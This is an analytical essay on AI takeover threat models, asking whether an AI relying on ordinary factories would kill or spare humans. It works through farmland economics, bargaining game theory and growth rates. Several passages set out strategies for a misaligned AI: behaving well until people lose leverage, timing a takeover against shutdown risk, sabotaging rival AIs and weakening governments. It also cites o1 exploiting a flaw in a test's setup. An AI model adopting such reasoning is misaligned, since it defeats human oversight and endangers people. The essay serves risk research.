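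Soares's post on why an AI would kill people compares people to domestic animals. He points out that the number of horses fell sharply once cars replaced them, and that the rest survive because people enjoy having them around. The horse example fits an AI without nanotechnology better than his other example, cows, which he thinks people would take apart if they knew how to make something better from the pieces. Horse numbers fell without anyone taking horses apart. But they fell largely because people stopped breeding horses, and people don't need an AI's permission to have children. They would still need to keep enough land and water to feed those children.

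### A story about farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts ways AI could cause human extinction by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Four of its categories cover killing intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI systems. In the fifth, nobody wants people dead, but many accept the deaths as an unavoidable side effect of industrial progress.

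One example begins with language models handling business letters and humanoid robots doing laundry. People grow fond of the robots, and some countries give them legal rights. By 2030 robots do almost all paid work and buy most of what the economy produces, and humans are a minority of consumers and voters. Region by region, covering fields with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on them. In some places the air and water become poisonous to people but remain harmless to the machines. Most of the remaining humans starve within a few years after farming ends.

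This is a story, and it contains no figures for land, food or pollution. The harm in it is also partly intentional, because the machines kill people who rebel "as pests". The dates look too early, since robots would have to go from rare to dominant in about four years.

The claim about farmland is surprisingly plausible, because a solar farm can earn far more per hectare than wheat. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes, worth around $800 at $230 a tonne. A hectare of solar farm averaging 20 watts per square metre generates about 1,750 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $52,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. Even if half of that pays for the panels, the rest is about thirty times the revenue from wheat. At the 5 watts per square metre that existing solar farms average, it would still be about eight times as much after the same deduction.

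Farmers stay in business today because a small area of land can supply all the electricity the world needs. If AI-run firms could always use more electricity, they would keep renting fields until food became expensive enough for farmers to outbid them. If electricity earns thirty times as much as wheat from the same field, wheat would have to cost over $7 a kilogram. A person who lived on nothing else would spend about $2,000 a year on it, instead of about $60. Many people couldn't pay that and could starve, even though nobody intended it.

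This assumes that the price of electricity would stay the same even as supply grew enormously, which is doubtful. Cheaper power would reduce what firms could pay for land and would let people grow food in less space. However, Bolinger and Bolinger expect solar developers to face rising land costs as they build more, because the supply of land, unlike that of panels, is fixed.

The story's politics are harder to believe than its economics. Governments already stop developers from building on some farmland, and they could stop robots too unless people had lost control of the robots, as Critch and Tsimerman assume. But the robots in the story also pledge to give their earnings to charity, and they still don't feed everyone, though they could afford to. Even at the inflated price, enough wheat for eight billion people would cost about $16 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of what the world economy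 produces now and a much smaller share of one that had grown many times over.

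## Whether slow and costly conversion gives reasons to leave humans in place

An AI that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would still have to maintain the panels, the factories and its own computers. At present only people can do that. If they starved before robots could take over their work, the AI would soon lose most of its electricity and its supply of new parts. Even an indifferent AI therefore has a reason to keep people alive until it is self-sufficient. It might also spare them afterwards, if doing so took very few resources.

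### Running on human industry

A data centre depends on many people besides the technicians inside it. Engineers balance the power grid from minute to minute, gas crews keep the turbines supplied, and the chips pass through companies in several countries. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan. An AI that controlled either ASML or the Taiwanese factories would still need the other.

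Yudkowsky accepts this point. In a forum discussion, he wrote that until a superintelligence had its own means of manufacturing, it would make no sense for it to kill the people who keep its computers on. He suggested that it might manufacture things with redesigned algae, since algae are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves. That is close to nanotechnology, so the suggestion doesn't help anyone who wants a version of the argument without nanotechnology.

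Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, proposed robots and factories as a substitute for nanotechnology. In the usual story, he notes, nanotechnology lets the AI build quickly, in secret and without human labour, and frees it from relying on a few data centres that people could bomb or unplug. In his scenario, the AI takes control of one country, probably through human figureheads, and has robots build more robots. Many would be humanoid so that they could operate machines designed for people. He expects chip factories to be the main difficulty and thinks the whole project might take about a year.

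Robots and factories could make an AI self-sufficient, but they are hard to hide. Turchin expects that other countries might see them and attack before they were finished, so the AI would be most vulnerable while building them. It could build underground, but then it couldn't use solar power. It would also have to get rid of its heat. Computers that use a gigawatt of power give off a gigawatt of heat, which satellites could detect.

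A year also looks too short. Turchin thinks the robot economy would need to grow to about the size of the present world economy. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, a country with a tenth of the world's industry would take almost four years to reach that size, and a country with a hundredth would take nearly eight. An AI could probably manage with a smaller economy, but it would need one that made every essential part, and no country has such an economy now.

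But secrecy may not be necessary. One of Turchin's readers pointed out that companies would gladly buy robots and robot-run data centres, and would help with whatever the robots could not yet do. The robots' part of the economy could then outgrow the human part in full view, since only people who already think robots might be dangerous would see a robot factory as a warning. This seems a likelier route to self-sufficiency than a secret programme in one country, because the AI's customers would pay for it.

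### Living on salvage

An AI might not need a working economy if it could survive on what people left behind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, debated this with a commenter on one of his essays. To isolate the disagreement, he imagined that everyone on Earth died at once, leaving an AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI ran on one chip connected to a solar panel and controlled two robots remotely.

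Byrnes thinks this AI would survive. It could collect chips and solar panels from houses and data centres, and each chip would run another copy of it. Solar panels can work for thirty years, and processors can last for decades if kept cool and free of dust. Students have built clumsy $20,000 robots that can vacuum and cook. Eventually the AI could make new chips with electron beams, a method far too slow for today's industry but one that needs much simpler machines. It could make up for the slowness by filling square kilometres of warehouses with these machines.

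The commenter had expected power grids to fail within days and the robots to stop working within weeks or months. They thought an AI in that position would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. After realising that Byrnes's AI didn't use the grid, the commenter agreed that it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

Much still depends on how many chips the AI needs. Byrnes assumes about one for each human-level mind, while some people think that controlling robots will always take thousands. If the AI starts with N working chips, loses a fraction f of them each year and needs at least M to keep going, it has

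ln(N/M) / f

years to start making new ones. With a million chips, annual losses of 5 percent and a minimum of 10,000, it has about 92 years. If it can manage with a single chip, it has 276. If it loses 20 percent a year, these figures fall to 23 and 69. The failure rates are made up, but the AI has at least two decades in every case, even when it needs ten thousand times as many chips as Byrnes assumes. Another reader raised a more serious problem, which is that each robot built from old car parts might be less reliable than the one that built it.

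Yudkowsky took a position between the two. He denied that a moderately intelligent system could restart a collapsed economy with existing robots, but expected a superintelligence could.

Even if salvage would work, an AI would have little reason to choose it. Suppose it started with a millionth of the world's present industrial capacity and could immediately grow at 0.59 a year. It would take 23 years to regain the present capacity, and probably much longer, because that growth rate assumes a complete economy. If it instead waited several years for people to finish automating their industries, it could take them all over intact. An AI that wanted resources would do better to wait, unless it expected someone to stop it in the meantime.

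### What people gain from the delay

Delay gives people a chance to notice what is happening. An AI that relies on ordinary industry has to order chips, connect substations and ship robots, all of which leave records. Byrnes's commenter added that delay makes a misbehaving AI easier to contain. A copy that escaped from an AI company would find few other places with enough computing power to run it, so it could do less harm at first.

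Delay also gives people bargaining power, but mostly as a group. An AI needs the workers who run mines, power stations and chip factories, along with those who feed and house them. It doesn't need all eight billion people, and it could usually replace a technician who refused to work for it with one who wanted the wage. People would have to act together, which is difficult when each company gains by automating faster than its competitors and each country fears falling behind the others.

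People's leverage over AI also declines as robots spread. Today people could shut down every data centre and still have food and water. Once AI systems run the farms, waterworks and power grids, a shutdown might hurt people almost as much as it hurt the AI. People therefore have the most leverage early on, when the danger is least obvious. A patient AI could behave well until people had lost that leverage, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it would keep cooperating.

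### Trade or conflict

Two sides disputing resources can usually do better by dividing them than by fighting, because fighting destroys some of what they both want. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from a war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

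More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning and D the share of resources that a war would destroy. The AI expects p × (1 − D) from fighting, and people expect (1 − p) × (1 − D). A peaceful division suits both sides if people's share lies between

(1 − p) × (1 − D) and 1 − p × (1 − D).

The table applies this to four situations. Apart from the row for Salib and Goldstein's example, the numbers are only illustrations.

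| Situation | AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | Share for people that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI depends on human labour | 50% | 90% | 5–95% |
| Salib and Goldstein's example | 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| Robots do most of the work | 90% | 20% | 8–28% |
| AI is self-sufficient | 99% | 1% | 1–2% |

There is always some division of resources that both sides prefer to war, but people's share shrinks as the AI needs them less. Even 1 percent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold could make people rich, although ordinary farming on 1 percent of the world's land would not feed them.

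The divisions also have to last. People who expect their position to weaken from the second row to the third might prefer to fight while they can still expect 40 percent. The AI could promise them a generous share later, but nobody could make it keep that promise. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar problem, in which people either trust an AI or shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can last. If it would gain or break even, the only stable outcome is conflict, because people who foresee a betrayal will try to shut the AI down. An AI that would at first lose by fighting might come to gain from it just by building more robots.

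Salib and Goldstein think the law could help. AI systems are currently property, so their owners may switch them off or retrain them at will. Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict as a game in which humans and AIs each get 3,000 points if they leave each other alone. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves it with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

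Courts can enforce small contracts, though. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, both will have earned more than 5,000 points after 1,667 trades, and neither will want to attack.

This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Discounting the future can defeat the argument, although Salib and Goldstein write that it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each trade is worth a fraction d as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer to trade. With one trade a year, a discount of even 1 percent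 would limit the total to 300 points, and the AI would attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation can fail if both sides know when the last trade will take place, and an AI that knew when robots would replace its human suppliers would know roughly when that would be.

Salib and Goldstein's argument also requires people to have something to sell after AI becomes better at every kind of work. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a productive party can gain by leaving some tasks to a less productive one. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might be able to prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 for it and spend the time on a client. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use all its computing power for more valuable work. But Salib and Goldstein accept that this fails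 if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. It would then have reason to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Land creates the same problem because it can produce either food or electricity. A person who lived on wheat would need about 750 square metres of field. A solar farm on that land, averaging 20 watts per square metre, would generate 15 kilowatts. Suppose a robot can do the person's job with 1 kilowatt of electricity and one processor. If the processor's other work is worth as much to the AI as 20 kilowatts, using the robot means giving up the equivalent of 21 kilowatts, so the AI would rather give up 15 to feed a person. If new chip factories make processors so plentiful that one is worth only 5 kilowatts, using the robot means giving up only 6, and the person's work no longer justifies the land needed to feed them. Factories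 can make more processors but not more land, so growth tends to end the processor shortage that made human work worth the land.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a more powerful AI might also solve its energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion. That would reduce its need for farmland, although fusion plants could eventually overheat the planet.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) makes a more basic objection to relying on comparative advantage. In its example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, yet trade saves Freedonia one hour of work out of 26 and Sylvania five out of 50. This proves that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better for Freedonia than taking Sylvania's land. Comparative advantage did not save horses after cars arrived, because buying their hay was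 not always profitable.

Europeans both traded with Native Americans and took their land, though Yudkowsky mentions them as an example of taking land instead of trading. In parts of North America they bought furs for generations, while settlers elsewhere took land to farm. Trade did not reliably protect Native Americans once Europeans wanted their land more than their goods.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory to challenge the hope that exchange or law will keep relations with AI good for people, whatever the AI cares about. It discusses the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people could live on income from their property under laws that both sides accept. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. It models a misaligned AI that can either trade with people or steal from them, and finds that a patient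 AI may have to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal. This makes sense while people produce something the AI wants, since farmers who expect to lose their harvest have little reason to plant. But an AI that wanted the farmers' land for solar panels would have no reason to encourage planting by paying for the harvest.

### Reasons to act early

The case for patience assumes that the AI will still be running when robots are ready to replace people. AI companies regularly retire old models, and they would probably shut down a model that they found to be misaligned. Suppose an attempt to take control now has a 10 percent chance of success, and an attempt in five years has a 90 percent chance. If the AI has a probability h each year of being shut down or retrained before then, waiting gives it an overall chance of

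0.9 × (1 − h)^5.

With h at 20 percent, this is about 29 percent, so the AI should wait. With h at 40 percent, it is 7 percent, so the AI should try now. The two options are equal when h is about 36 percent, or about 20 percent if self-sufficiency is ten years away instead of five. Slow industrial growth can therefore make an early attempt more attractive to an AI that doesn't expect to last. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have less reason to hurry.

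An early attempt would also be more likely to fail, and a failure that did limited damage might persuade governments to act. People could weaken an AI's reason to make an early attempt by making shutdown less final. For example, a company could promise to store retired models instead of deleting them, although this would only influence an AI that believed the promise and cared about being restored.

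Slow growth also makes rivals more of a threat, which gives the leading AI more reason to keep them from starting. Soares has argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the first has a reason to stop them. An AI whose factories doubled every few hours could be far ahead before a competitor appeared. If the factories doubled every fourteen months, a competitor that started a year later with equal resources would be less than one doubling behind.

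An AI could prevent rival AIs from being developed without removing people. It might buy up the supply of chips, sabotage a rival's training, or persuade governments to ban new models, which some governments might already see as a sensible precaution. Most people could go on living much as before while losing their best means of resisting later.

People would probably resist if they saw industry ruining their air and farmland, so an AI that planned to expand industry that much would have a reason to weaken governments first. The destruction would be a side effect, but it might come only after the AI had deliberately taken power.

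### Sunlight for the Earth

A self-sufficient AI no longer needs human labour, but it might still leave people alone if sparing them took almost none of its resources. Some people expect this because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky argues in an essay that being able to spare people easily doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that collects all its light. The Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10^-10 of that light, so the AI would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.

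The answer is correct for an AI that places no value on people, since it has no reason to accept any loss for their sake. Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want so much sunlight. He points to a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup and used it to start the program with a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that training on hard problems produces this persistence and that companies will keep training this way because persistent systems earn more. The test is good evidence of persistence in finishing a task, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI would keep gathering resources afterward.

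Christiano's reply concerns an AI that cares slightly about people. He estimated that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, so even a very weak preference for human survival could outweigh the gain. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things that matter to them only a little, such as protecting wildlife and honouring gods they may not believe in.

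An AI's preference for human survival might be too weak to save anyone. Suppose an AI values everything else it could ever make at 1 and human survival at one trillionth. If saving people takes a billionth of its resources, it will save nobody. It won't set aside a trillionth as a compromise unless that would produce something it values. Soares also doubts that an AI would care in the right way. He thinks getting it to care even a little about people as they actually are is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI that liked something roughly similar to people might replace them with a version it preferred.

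Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward it. It still puts the chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, and the chance that it would kill everyone at 15 percent. A slight motive could fail if the AI was impatient, was racing against other AIs, or never got round to such a minor goal. One reader accepted much of this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and nobody has data that could settle the difference.

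An AI could also keep people alive without preserving their habitat. Redwood Research notes that an AI with a very weak motive to keep people alive might put them in shelters while it boiled the oceans. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies use only 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total. But if people grew wheat on open fields, the land they used would deprive the AI of 15 kilowatts per person, or 120 terawatts for everyone, which is six times the world's present energy use. An AI that cared only slightly about people would have a strong incentive to find them a diet that required less energy.

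### What it would cost to spare the land

An AI that could collect all the Sun's light would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving people the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI with ordinary factories would begin on Earth, where people's land is a much larger share of what it could use. If it could build solar farms only on land, and all land were equally good, leaving people half the land would halve the solar energy it could collect while it stayed on Earth.

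The cost is different if the AI can continue to grow in space. Suppose it fills all the land it allows itself and then expands beyond the Earth at the same rate. If it has left half the land alone, it starts from half the size and reaches every later size one doubling time late. At 0.45 a year, Binder's rate for a solar-powered economy, that is about a year and a half. For a reserve that covers a share r of the land, the delay at growth rate g is

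ln(1/(1 − r)) / g.

| Where the AI can expand | What it costs to leave people half the land |
|---|---|
| Land only | 50% of its solar income, permanently |
| Land and sea | About 15%, permanently |
| Land first, then space | A delay of about 1.5 years |
| Everywhere the Sun shines | Less than a billionth |

How much a delay matters depends on the AI. An AI that plans for billions of years would lose around a billionth of its time, while one that discounts the future by 5 percent a year would lose almost 8 percent of everything it values. The loss could be larger in a race. If two AIs are equal and only one leaves half its land to people, that one will end up with a third of their combined resources instead of half. If both left the same share, neither would fall behind, but each would need some way to check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

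Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, and Redwood Research gives a similar figure. At a growth rate of 0.45 a year, a month's delay would allow a reserve of only about 4 percent of the land, less than half the area people now use for crops. Keeping all the present cropland would delay the AI by almost three months. The delay could be limited to a month only if the AI grew faster than Binder expects or people got their food from much less land.

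The AI might also lose nothing by sparing the farmland if it could start growing in space while it still had empty desert to build on. But it would have to mine and manufacture on the Moon or the asteroids with ordinary machines, and building an industry there from nothing could take decades. Solar farms could fill much of the Earth's land sooner than that.

People would be in the most danger after an AI stopped needing their labour and before it could easily expand elsewhere. During that time, the AI could have to give up half its income to leave them their land. If it cared about them slightly, it would readily give up a billionth of its income for them, but it might not give up half. This period might last only weeks with molecular nanotechnology, but could last decades with ordinary factories.
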